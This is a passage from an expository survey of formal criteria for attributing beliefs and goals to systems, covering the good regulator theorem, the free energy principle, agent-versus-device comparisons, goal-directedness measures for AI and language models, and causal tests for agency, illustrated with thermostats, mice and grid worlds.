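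| Thermostat | Temperature | New temperature | Reading | Next thermostat state | Still good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | 2 | 3 | high | off | yes |
| off | 3 | 2 | low | heat | yes |
| heat | 3 | 4 | high | off | no |
| off | 2 | 1 | low | heat | no |

The combinations (heat, 2) and (off, 3) lead to each other, and the remaining two lead out of the good set. The only regulating set is therefore

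$$R = \{(\text{heat}, 2), (\text{off}, 3)\}.$$

The regulating set pairs the state heat only with temperature 2 and the state off only with temperature 3. An observer can therefore interpret heat as the belief that the temperature is 2, and off as the belief that it is 3. Each belief is a set of possibilities, without probabilities.

The beliefs also change as they should. In the heat state, the thermostat believes that the temperature is 2. It heats the room, so it should expect a temperature of 3 and a high reading. After that reading it enters the off state, in which it believes that the temperature is 3. A step without heating should then bring the temperature to 2 and give a low reading, after which the thermostat returns to the heat state. At every step it correctly believes that the temperature is good.

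### Why every good regulator passes

The same procedure works for any good regulator. Let $m$ be an internal state and $y$ a state of the environment. The belief map $\psi$ lists the environment states that the regulating set pairs with $m$. A second function, the normative map $\phi$, lists those that the good set pairs with $m$:

$$\psi(m) = \{y : (m, y) \in R\}, \qquad \phi(m) = \{y : (m, y) \in G\}.$$

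For the thermostat, $\phi$ gives $\{2, 3\}$ in both states, since these are the temperatures at which its attributed goal is met.

To update a belief, the observer works out what the system's action would lead to from each environment state in the old belief, then discards any result that would have come with a different sensor reading. The new belief must contain all the remaining states and may contain others. Virgo and colleagues call the system a subjective good regulator if every update meets this condition, $\psi(m)$ lies within $\phi(m)$ for every $m$, and at least one internal state has a non-empty belief. Such a system can be interpreted as always believing that its goal is met.

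Their theorem states that a system is a good regulator, with sets $G$ and $R$, if and only if it is a subjective good regulator with the maps $\phi$ and $\psi$ and the environment itself as its model. The proof matches the conditions one by one:

- The regulating set has a member exactly when some internal state has a belief that is not empty.
- The regulating set lies within the good set exactly when every belief lies within what the normative map allows.
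- Members of the regulating set lead only to other members exactly when the beliefs update consistently. If $(m, y)$ leads to $(m', y')$, then $y'$ must be among the states paired with $m'$. Requiring this for every $y$ in $\psi(m)$ means that the new belief contains every possibility that survives the update.

The proof is short because the belief map contains the same information as the regulating set, sorted by internal state. The theorem therefore needs no assumption about simplicity or perfect observation. It shows that the information in the regulating set behaves like a set of beliefs, but it adds no further information about the system.

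Virgo and colleagues prove the result only for deterministic systems in discrete time, and say that it is not obvious how to extend it to random systems. The result therefore doesn't cover the worn relay or the 90% sensor.

### Forgetting, and being wrong

If the observer also counts temperature 1 as good, the thermostat can lose information that it doesn't need. One regulating set is now (heat, 1), (heat, 2) and (off, 3), so the heat state carries the belief "1 or 2". If the thermostat heats the room from this state and gets a low reading, the temperature must now be 2, because a starting temperature of 2 would have led to 3 and a high reading. But the thermostat stays in the heat state, so its belief is still "1 or 2".

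The largest regulating set for this good set also contains (off, 1) and (off, 2). If the observer uses it, the thermostat's belief when off is "1, 2 or 3", which means only that the room is in a good state. So the beliefs depend on which regulating set the observer picks, as well as on the thermostat and the room. Virgo and colleagues note that if any regulating set exists, there is always a largest one, but a smaller one may be much easier to find.

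A system that starts inside its regulating set never has a false belief, because the set pairs each internal state with every environment state that could accompany it. Under Biehl and Virgo's criterion, by contrast, a machine can be consistently wrong forever. A system that starts outside its regulating set can still have false beliefs. With the original good set, suppose the thermostat starts in the heat state at temperature 3. It believes that the temperature is 2. After heating, the temperature is 4, but the thermostat believes that it is 3. It then leaves the heater off and should expect a low reading, but the temperature falls only to 3 and the reading is high, which was impossible according to its beliefs. The thermostat stays in the off state, which carries the belief that the temperature is 3, and that belief is now true.

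The environment in the theorem need not be the real one either. The theorem requires that the system would succeed in the environment its beliefs are about, but the system need never be there. An observer may attribute beliefs about a certain room to a thermostat in a shop if the thermostat would keep that room within bounds. If the biologist's worm finds food in soil, its beliefs can be about soil. A worm that starves in soil cannot be a good regulator there if the good set contains only states in which it is fed, but it may be one in some other environment.

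### Doorstops and detectives

Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, whose job is to hold a door open. It has one internal state, one action and no varying sensor input. If the door stays open, the doorstop is a good regulator and, by the theorem, can be interpreted as believing that the door and its surroundings are in some state within the regulating set. This belief never changes, because each state in the set leads to another state in the set.

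The doorstop is thus like Dennett's lectern. Its model of the door may be complicated, but its belief does not depend on anything that happens inside the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and doubt that anyone should take it seriously.

Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who searches for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects until one is left. A regulating set for this task would pair the detective's many internal states with different sets of possible culprits, so the attributed beliefs would reflect what the detective has learned. The researchers describe the detective as highly intertwined with the environment, meaning that success depends on feedback between the detective's states and the environment's. Thermostats and many systems studied in artificial life fall between the doorstop and the detective.

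This explains how some systems manage without an apparent model. They have one, but it may be nearly trivial because their bodies and surroundings do most of the regulating. The paper also rejects Conant and Ashby's advice to begin every design with a model. The theorem doesn't justify that advice, since a doorstop needs no model-building. However, the paper doesn't define a measure of intertwinedness, so the theorem alone can't be used to determine how far a given thermostat is from a doorstop.

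### The internal model principle

The internal model principle is control theory's version of the claim. Suppose a controller has to hold a greenhouse at exactly 20 degrees while the temperature outside rises and falls in the same way every day. The heating has to follow a daily cycle too. But while the greenhouse stays at 20 degrees the error is zero, so a controller whose only input is the error must generate the cycle itself. It must therefore contain something that runs in step with the outside temperature.

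In 2025, Baltieri and colleagues reviewed control theorists Hepburn and Wonham's abstract version of the principle and listed its assumptions. The environment, here the weather, produces disturbances, and nothing influences it. The controller acts on the "plant", here the greenhouse, and observes the plant's whole state. From any starting state, the combined system of environment, controller and plant must eventually reach the target states and stay there. From then on, the controller must run without feedback, so its next state depends only on its present one.

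Under these assumptions, the controller models the combined system of environment, plant and controller, meaning that a map sends each state of the combined system to a controller state so that the controller's states change in step with the system's. To show that the controller models the environment alone, Hepburn and Wonham also need to assume that, in the long run, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the combined system. Baltieri and colleagues find this hard to justify in practice. They also point out that many controllers still use feedback at the target. If random gusts cool the greenhouse and the target allows a margin of a degree, the controller has to keep reacting to hold the temperature within that margin.

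*The Internal Model Principle* explains a version with only a controller and an environment, in which the condition of running without feedback is easier to check. The four-temperature thermostat meets this condition. Once the room has settled into moving between temperatures 2 and 3, the thermostat alternates between heat and off at each step, so a timer could replace the sensor.

Baltieri and colleagues then derive beliefs from such a model by reversing the map. Each controller state carries the belief that the modelled system is in one of the states that the map sends to that controller state. In the greenhouse, the controller state for six in the morning would carry the belief that the weather is at the six o'clock point of its cycle. These beliefs satisfy a version of the consistency equation that uses sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. A controller that is a model in the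 control theorist's sense therefore also has a model in the sense of an interpretation map.

Beliefs obtained this way are of a narrow kind. Sensor readings never affect them, because the controller no longer uses feedback, and no two controller states can share a possibility. This rules out beliefs like a detective's, which change with the evidence and often overlap. The good regulator theorem allows such beliefs, and it doesn't require the controller to observe the whole plant. This matters even for the thermostat, whose sensor cannot distinguish temperature 1 from 2, and much more for an animal, which senses only a small part of its surroundings.

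### The free energy principle

The free energy principle extends the claim about beliefs to any physical system that persists and has a boundary separating it from its surroundings. Active inference is a closely related theory. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), it treats living agents as minimising variational free energy, a quantity that depends on a model of how the world produces their observations.

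The argument assumes a statistically steady pattern and a boundary that is a Markov blanket, which means that once the boundary's state is known, the system's interior gives no further information about the outside. Each boundary state then has a typical internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Pairing the two gives what Friston and others call a synchronisation map, which assigns beliefs about the outside to internal states. The map exists only if boundary states with the same typical internal state also have the same distribution over external states.

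A stone in a stream shows how little this may require. Its surface temperature is related to both its core temperature and the water temperature. If these relations are steady enough, the core temperature can serve as a belief about the water. Like the doorstop, the stone meets the formal conditions without doing anything most people would call believing.

Virgo and colleagues see a resemblance to their own proof, in which the belief map comes from a regulating set in roughly the way that the synchronisation map comes from a steady pattern. But they let the observer choose which states are good, whereas the free energy principle starts from the system's persistence. They suggest that their framework could include persistence if the good set contained all the states in which the system still exists.

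In 2021, Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai gave counterexamples to a central step in the original derivation of the free energy principle, and showed that different papers had used non-equivalent definitions of the Markov blanket. They concluded that the derivation did not justify describing systems in terms of Bayesian inference, but left open whether the general idea could work. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that these observations concerned an early formulation. They discussed which influences between a system's parts the argument allows, and distinguished exact from approximate inference.

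Other critics, including Jelle Bruineberg, object to treating Markov blankets as physical boundaries. A Markov blanket is a feature of a statistical model, and they argue that finding one doesn't show that nature contains a corresponding boundary between an agent and its world. Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston answered that the free energy principle is a modelling tool, which describes systems as if they were modelling their surroundings. Read that way, the principle is close to the as-if approach of Virgo and colleagues. Their theorem grew partly out of an attempt to remove the approximations and technical assumptions from one of Friston's papers, but they say they don't know whether the two results are related in a precise way.

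## Requiring that the agent description explain better than a mechanical one

A doorstop and a stone in a stream can each satisfy a formal criterion for having beliefs, but attributing beliefs to them doesn't help anyone predict what they will do. Dennett considered that reason enough not to treat such things as agents. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this test of predictive usefulness quantitative. An observer records what a system does, calculates how well an agent description and a mechanical description each predict the record, and compares the two. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework lacks such a test. It determines which beliefs and goals an observer can consistently attribute to a system, but not which are worth attributing.

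Orseau and colleagues begin with informal examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Their last example is the policy network of the program AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

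### Devices and agents as rival predictors

In this account, a device is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next output, based on everything the system has received and done so far. An agent description also gives probabilities for outputs, but the observer derives them from a goal, by working out which actions would best serve that goal in the environment and expecting the system to choose mostly those.

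The observer doesn't know in advance which device or which goal to consider, so the method averages over many of each. Let $x$ be the recorded inputs and $y$ the recorded outputs. Each device $d$ has a prior weight $w_d$, each goal $u$ has a prior weight $w_u$, and each set of weights adds up to 1. The two averages are

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x),$$

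where $\pi_u(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a system pursuing $u$ would produce these outputs. Orseau and colleagues give devices and agents a prior probability of one half each. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the system is an agent is then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}.$$

If the record has an average probability of 1/100 under the goals and 1/900 under the devices, the system is an agent with probability 0.9. A class that contains a rule for every possible behaviour has no automatic advantage, because its prior weight is spread over all those rules.

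Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best actions with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. They do not fix the error rate $\varepsilon$, but average over all values from 0 to 1. For a record of $T$ steps in which the system took a best action $k$ times, this average contributes the factor

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{k}^{-1}.$$

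At each step the observer also divides by the number of equally good actions or, if the system made a mistake, by the number of worse ones. For example, if a system takes the single best action at each of 24 steps, its record has a probability of 1/25 under the right goal, compared with about 1 in 280 trillion if it guessed at random among four actions.

### The balloon experiments

The test system was a triangle that could move up, down, left or right on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle had no mechanism of its own, because the experimenters chose its moves.

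The device model assumed that the system responded only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, which could be a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons. This gave 24 possible contexts, and the model learned how the system behaved in each. If the system had made a certain move in $n$ of its $N$ previous visits to a context, the model gave that move a probability of $(n+1)/(N+4)$ on the next visit. The agent model had four equally weighted goals, one for reaching each balloon, and used the layout of the grid to work out the best moves.

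Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the whole sequence of moves. Lower numbers mean better prediction, and a difference of 2.3 makes one description ten times as probable as the other.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
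| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

For the circling triangle, the four goals predict worse than random guessing, which would score 34.66. The triangle that turns at walls might tempt an observer to say that it wants to avoid them, but a simple reactive rule covers everything it does. (The paper prints a gap of 17.24 between the descriptions in this case, although its own scores differ by 25.46. The device description is far ahead either way.)

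The triangle that reached the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It still counts as an agent, by odds of nearly 100,000 to 1, because a system that was not heading for this balloon would have been unlikely to reach it. The random triangle has a 0.92 probability of being a device, but random guessing would score 138.63, which is better than either the device or the agent description.

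In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. The device model scored 64.49, better than the 92.14 of an agent model with a single fixed goal, so the triangle looked like a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. The agent model's score improved to 30.30, and the triangle looked like an agent.

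### How much depends on the observer

With equal priors, that one change to the agent model moved the odds from about a trillion to one in favor of a device to about 700 trillion to one in favor of an agent, even though the triangle's moves were the same. Letting agents change their minds is reasonable, since people do, but the example shows that an extreme probability from this method can depend on an assumption the observer could easily have made differently.

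The starting odds matter less, at least for long records. The record of the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon favors the agent description by about 940 to 1, so an observer who had thought beforehand that only one system in a thousand was an agent would end up with close to even odds. With the same four goals, no ordinary prior would make the agent description of the circling triangle more probable than the mechanical one.

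The agent description could still win if the observer added a fifth goal, to keep going round the same loop, and gave all five equal weight. Each of the 25 moves would then be the only best action for the new goal, so the agent model would give the record a probability of about 1/5 × 1/26, or 1 in 130. Its score would fall to 4.87, well below the device's 18.01. To restore the original result, the observer would have to give the new goal a prior weight of less than about one in 2.5 million. Most people would call the goal contrived, but the method leaves the observer to decide how contrived it is.

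The choice of devices matters just as much, as Dennett's lectern shows. Suppose the lectern can stay put or move in one of three directions, and it stays put for 100 steps in an unchanging context. The device model used in the experiments has to learn this behavior from scratch and assigns the record a probability of 1 in 176,851. If one of four goals is to remain in the same place, the agent model assigns it 1/4 × 1/101, or 1 in 404. The agent description is then favored by more than 400 to 1. If the observer instead reserves half of the device prior for rules that repeat one action forever, the device description gets a probability of at least 1/8 and is favored by about 50 to 1.

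Orseau and colleagues considered a more principled prior, based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. It gives each computable device a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program that describes it. A rule that always gives the same output has a short program, so the lectern would not be mistaken for an agent. But a planner combined with a goal is also a program, so every agent is also one of the devices, with a description longer by the fixed length of the planner. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the agent description can never be favored over the device description by a factor of more than $2^{1000}$, however long the observer watches.

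A prior that also penalises long computations weakens this limit, because it penalises a device for the computation it uses to plan. An agent description avoids this penalty, since the method doesn't count the computation needed to find the best actions. Orseau and colleagues warn that almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, giving goals a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$, but do not derive the factor of 2.

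Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that whether to classify a system as an agent depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation. They call the result a subjective probability, and mention that one could choose a prior to suit an observer's background knowledge and computing power. Dennett's Martians would then have a different prior from ours. Orseau and colleagues did not test how far their verdicts match human judgements, but they say this would be worth finding out.

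*Formalising the intentional stance 2* describes the aim of Orseau and colleagues as telling agents from non-agents empirically, assuming that both classes are already well defined. Their calculation does need two defined classes. But they also say that every physical system can be described either way, so "the probability that the system is an agent" is best read as a measure of which description explains the system better. McGregor and colleagues, who use the two descriptions side by side, object to treating them as competing hypotheses.

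### Scoring one goal against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. Under its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a system is goal-directed towards a utility function, a numerical statement of a goal, to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted better than chance by assuming that it maximises that function.

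Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. It can tell where the cheese is, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The proposed utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To turn this goal into predictions, MacDermott and colleagues take every average utility that a mouse could achieve and find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This covers every level of competence while assuming as little else as possible. For a single decision, the resulting probabilities are

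$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])},$$

where $s$ is the position of the cheese, $d$ is the move and $\beta$ measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it makes fewer mistakes.

The observer chooses the $\beta$ that predicts the mouse best, which here is $\ln 2$. The move towards the cheese then has weight $e^{\ln 2} = 2$ and the move away has weight 1/2, giving probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is

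$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50,$$

compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

A mouse that ran away from the cheese with probability 0.8 would also score 0.19, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as equally consistent success. They also prove that rescaling the utilities leaves the score unchanged, and that the score is zero for any utility the system cannot affect.

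The measure is based on an idea of Dennett's, but it compares the agent description with random choice instead of the mechanical description he used. For the mouse, the rule "move towards the smell of cheese with probability 0.8" predicts behaviour exactly as well as the goal does and would also score 0.19. A thermostat gets the maximum score for any goal that makes each of its choices the single best one, even if the observer has its wiring diagram. A high score therefore shows that a goal helps predict behaviour, but not that it does so better than a description of the mechanism.

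### What the cliff experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid called CliffWorld. An agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 0.3 probability of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

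They first made the agent's policy increasingly random. When one action in ten was random, the score for the environment's own reward was 2.4. It fell to 0.20 when half the actions were random, and to less than 0.01 at 70% and above. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The resulting scores were higher, at 26.1 and 2.9 for the first two policies, but also fell almost to zero.

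The second experiment used optimal policies and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The scores for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as a decline, although the last score is slightly higher than the third. They explain that success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit when more policies achieve it. The best utility function found by the search scored between 32 and 36 throughout. When the goal was large, the optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the true one.

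The search results are only lower bounds. With the one-square goal, the search averaged 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward, even though a perfect search over all utility functions would score at least as high as the true reward.

The two experiments together also suggest that the measure is very sensitive to the kind of mistakes a system makes. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward, but the score fell to 2.4 when one action in ten was random. This is probably because the best-fitting $\beta$ always gives a model with the same average reward as the real policy. Random steps onto the cliff reduce the reward so much that the model has to be much more erratic than the agent to match its average. A system that knows the way but occasionally takes a random step could therefore get nearly the same score as one that doesn't know the way.

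The observer has to choose which variables the utility may depend on, just as the observer has to choose the list of goals in Orseau and colleagues' method. If the utility may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because it can be interpreted as wanting to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore tell us little. The score can also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable that the system pursues. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for a goal, and that the system may still have one.

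### Later measures

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and then picking a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They count a policy as goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it.

In the heater problem, the result depends heavily on the rewards. Picking one of the four deterministic policies at random gives each a probability of 1/4. If the random rewards depend only on whether the room is cold or warm, the optimal policy is always to heat or never to heat, with probability 1/2 each. A heater stuck on therefore gets a ratio of 2, and a working thermostat gets 0. The thermostat's policy is optimal only for rewards that also penalize heating.

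Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) and others from only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier given the copies' internal activations could distinguish them by how they were trained, even on a second set of problems. They treat learning from few tokens as analogous to pursuing a reward that comes rarely. Without that analogy, the result shows only that the training method has a detectable effect on the activations.

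A low score can also mean that a system tried and failed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's performance on a task with what its abilities would allow. For instance, a model has to measure blocks to build a tower of a given height, so the paper accounts for how accurately it does so. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than chance, and 1 means that it made full use of its abilities, even if it often got the task wrong. The score measures whether a model uses its abilities on a known task, not whether a goal predicts what it does.

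In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the moves of the language model GPT-OSS-20B with optimal moves in grid worlds. The model made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but picked up the key in 17%. Three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Assuming that the model wants to reach the goal square therefore predicts most of its moves, and assuming that it also places some value on keys would probably predict its mistakes better.

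Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify a system's goal, partly because a system with a different goal may behave well when that is useful to it. They also examined the model's internal activations and recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

### Whether the result is objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, and that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of its examples, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering about is no worse than any other way of trying to get cheese. In another, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

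MEG is zero in both cases if every action leads to the same expected utility, because the goal then doesn't help predict which action is taken. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise that this happens when the cheese is missing, but reply that no behaviour could score higher in that situation, so a score of zero does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues would agree, because they treat the score as a measure of evidence.

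Orseau and colleagues had already called their probability subjective. But two observers who agree on the devices, the goals and the prior weights will calculate the same probability from the same record. The result is objective in that limited sense, as Dennett thought the success of the intentional stance was.

Rajcic and Søgaard's other objections are harder to answer. When two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. Even with one mouse, it is unclear how precisely to specify the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow. In a grid where the cheese is the only yellow object, all three goals predict the same moves and get the same score. Watching for longer would not distinguish them unless an experimenter changed what is in the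 grid.

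## Requiring that the system adapt when its actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The definition is based on experiments like painting cheese blue to find out whether a mouse wants cheese or something yellow.

For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to fit exactly in a pipe blocks the water as well as any plug an engineer could make, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the firm as an agent and call the rock accidentally optimal.

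They have two objections to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. That method considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock as an agent, much as it did the lectern under one choice of devices. It also reveals little about a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no goal can describe such a short record more briefly than the record itself. Under the new criterion, even a system with one binary choice can be shown to be an agent, provided somebody can change the choice's effect.

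### A mouse on ice

The paper's smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Getting it is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese with probability

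$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

compared with 0.3 if it steps left.

Kenton and colleagues describe such a system by a causal model, in which each variable has a rule that determines its value from the variables that directly affect it. The mouse's step affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. These three are the object-level variables, and each has a matching mechanism variable that represents its rule. The mechanism variables are how the mouse chooses its step, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese is placed.

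An intervention sets a variable from outside. Pushing the mouse to the left on a single trial is an object-level intervention, which the mouse has no chance to prepare for. Resurfacing the floor for every trial is a mechanism intervention, since the mouse can learn how the new surface behaves. The test for agency uses mechanism interventions to check whether the mouse changes how it chooses in response.

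The procedure changes one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, stepping left becomes the better choice by 0.7 to 0.3. A mouse that has learned of the change will switch. It will also switch if the cheese's probabilities stay the same but the ice is so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four. Kenton and colleagues record each response as an arrow from the changed mechanism to the mouse's decision rule.

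The arrows do not yet distinguish what the mouse wants from what it merely uses. For that, the experimenter cuts some of the causal links. An arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V is "terminal" if it meets two conditions:

1. V's rule still responds to changes in W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it affects.
2. V's rule stops responding once the experimenter has cut V off from everything it affects.

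The procedure then labels V a decision and W a utility, meaning something that the agent values for its own sake.

If the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, wherever the mouse is standing, the mouse no longer has a reason to care about the ice, and its choices stop depending on the ice. The arrow from the ice therefore fails the first condition, and the mouse's position is only a means to getting cheese. Getting the cheese affects nothing further in the model, so there are no effects to cut and the first condition holds. If a conveyor belt instead carries the mouse to a random square whichever way it steps, moving the cheese doesn't change the mouse's choice, so the second condition holds too. The procedure therefore labels the step a decision and getting the cheese a utility.

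Kenton and colleagues also applied the method to a proposed safeguard for recommendation systems. To discourage a system from pushing users towards extreme opinions, designers might reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. But if engineers fit that model to past data, the system's policy adapts to how recommendations change people's opinions. If opinions had responded differently, the data, the model and finally the policy would all have been different. Kenton and colleagues take this adaptation, which the usual diagram of the decision problem leaves out, as a sign of goal-directed influence.

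### What the procedure takes for granted

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct decisions and utilities under five assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change in a mechanism. They must always break ties between equally good choices in the same way, since a mouse that switched for no reason would seem to be responding to something. Only decisions may adapt in the way that produces terminal arrows. The experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable. Each separate cluster of linked decisions and utilities must belong to exactly one agent.

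So the theorem shows that the procedure finds the agents in a system already made up of rational agents and passive mechanisms, but not that the definition of agency is right. A mouse that failed to notice the new ice would violate the assumptions, and the experiment could wrongly classify it as passive. If a human and a robot assistant share one goal, the procedure treats them as a single agent.

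The labels also depend on which variables the observer includes. In one of the paper's examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are correct or not. If the model contains all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself is labeled a decision aimed at correct readings. If the observer leaves out the readings, the blueprint is labeled a decision aimed at producing a certain kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and hold that something is or isn't a decision relative to the chosen variables.

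### A thermostat wired to a cooler

Suppose an electrician connects the household thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the sensor gives a low reading and the thermostat switches on the cooler. The cooler keeps the room cold, so the next reading is also low and the thermostat leaves the cooler on.

With the rewards and discount factor of the earlier heater problem, keeping the cooler on forever in a room that stays cold incurs a penalty of 0.25 per step and is worth −0.5 in total. Leaving it off is worth 0, so the best rule for the rewired room is never to switch the cooler on. The thermostat doesn't adopt this rule, because nothing in it responds to the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues use this example and conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent.

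Biehl and Virgo's criterion does not depend on the real environment, so it gives the rewired thermostat the same interpretation as before. In the attributed model, a heated room stays cold with probability 0.2, so a long run of low readings is unlikely but not impossible. After each low reading, the thermostat still counts as correctly believing, under that model, that the room is cold, and heating is still the best response. The observer can say that the thermostat has a false belief about what its output does. Kenton and colleagues instead test whether the system would correct the error.

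### Who does the adapting

If the thermostat's designers had known that it would control a cooler, they would probably have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. If the effects of the actions change before training, the training process will usually produce a different policy. After training, the policy is frozen and generally will not adapt, so they consider the training process an agent, but not the policy it produced.

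In Biehl and Virgo's approach, a machine's interpretations don't depend on its history. A thermostat assembled by chance in a scrapyard would have the same interpretations as one from a factory, since both have the same states and outputs. Kenton and colleagues' test can distinguish them, because only the factory thermostat has a creation process that would have responded to the cooler. Kenton and colleagues admit that considering this process may seem inconvenient, but argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

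However, many inert objects also have makers. A carpenter who cuts a doorstop to fit under a door would have cut a thicker one for a larger gap, so the doorstop together with the carpenter passes the test, just as the thermometer did in the model without a blueprint. This result is sensible if the question is what the doorstop is for, but wrong if the question is whether the doorstop itself pursues anything, because it was the carpenter who would have adapted. An investigator therefore has to specify whether the test applies to the object alone or to the object together with its maker.

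A machine can adapt on its own. A thermostat with an extra circuit could check whether the room gets warmer after it calls for heat, and reverse its output if the room gets colder. Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on how much time the observer treats as one trial. The paper's appendix describes a program that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a payoff. Its rule for choosing in each round adapts to earlier payoffs. But its code never changes, so an observer who treated all the rounds as one long trial would see a fixed policy.

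### What a doctor's choices reveal

A householder who hears about the cooler can turn it off without trial and error because she already knows what coolers do to rooms. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask how much a system must know to adapt in this way. They tell the agent exactly what has changed in its environment but give it no chance to practise. They prove that if the agent still chooses well after a sufficiently wide range of changes, its choices determine a causal model of the environment.

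One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. The following version adds numbers to show how the proof works. Every patient has either a bacterial or a viral infection. The doctor can't tell which, and must prescribe either an antibiotic or an antiviral. The right drug is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An investigator wants to learn about $P$, the probability that a vaccinated patient's infection is bacterial, from the doctor's prescriptions.

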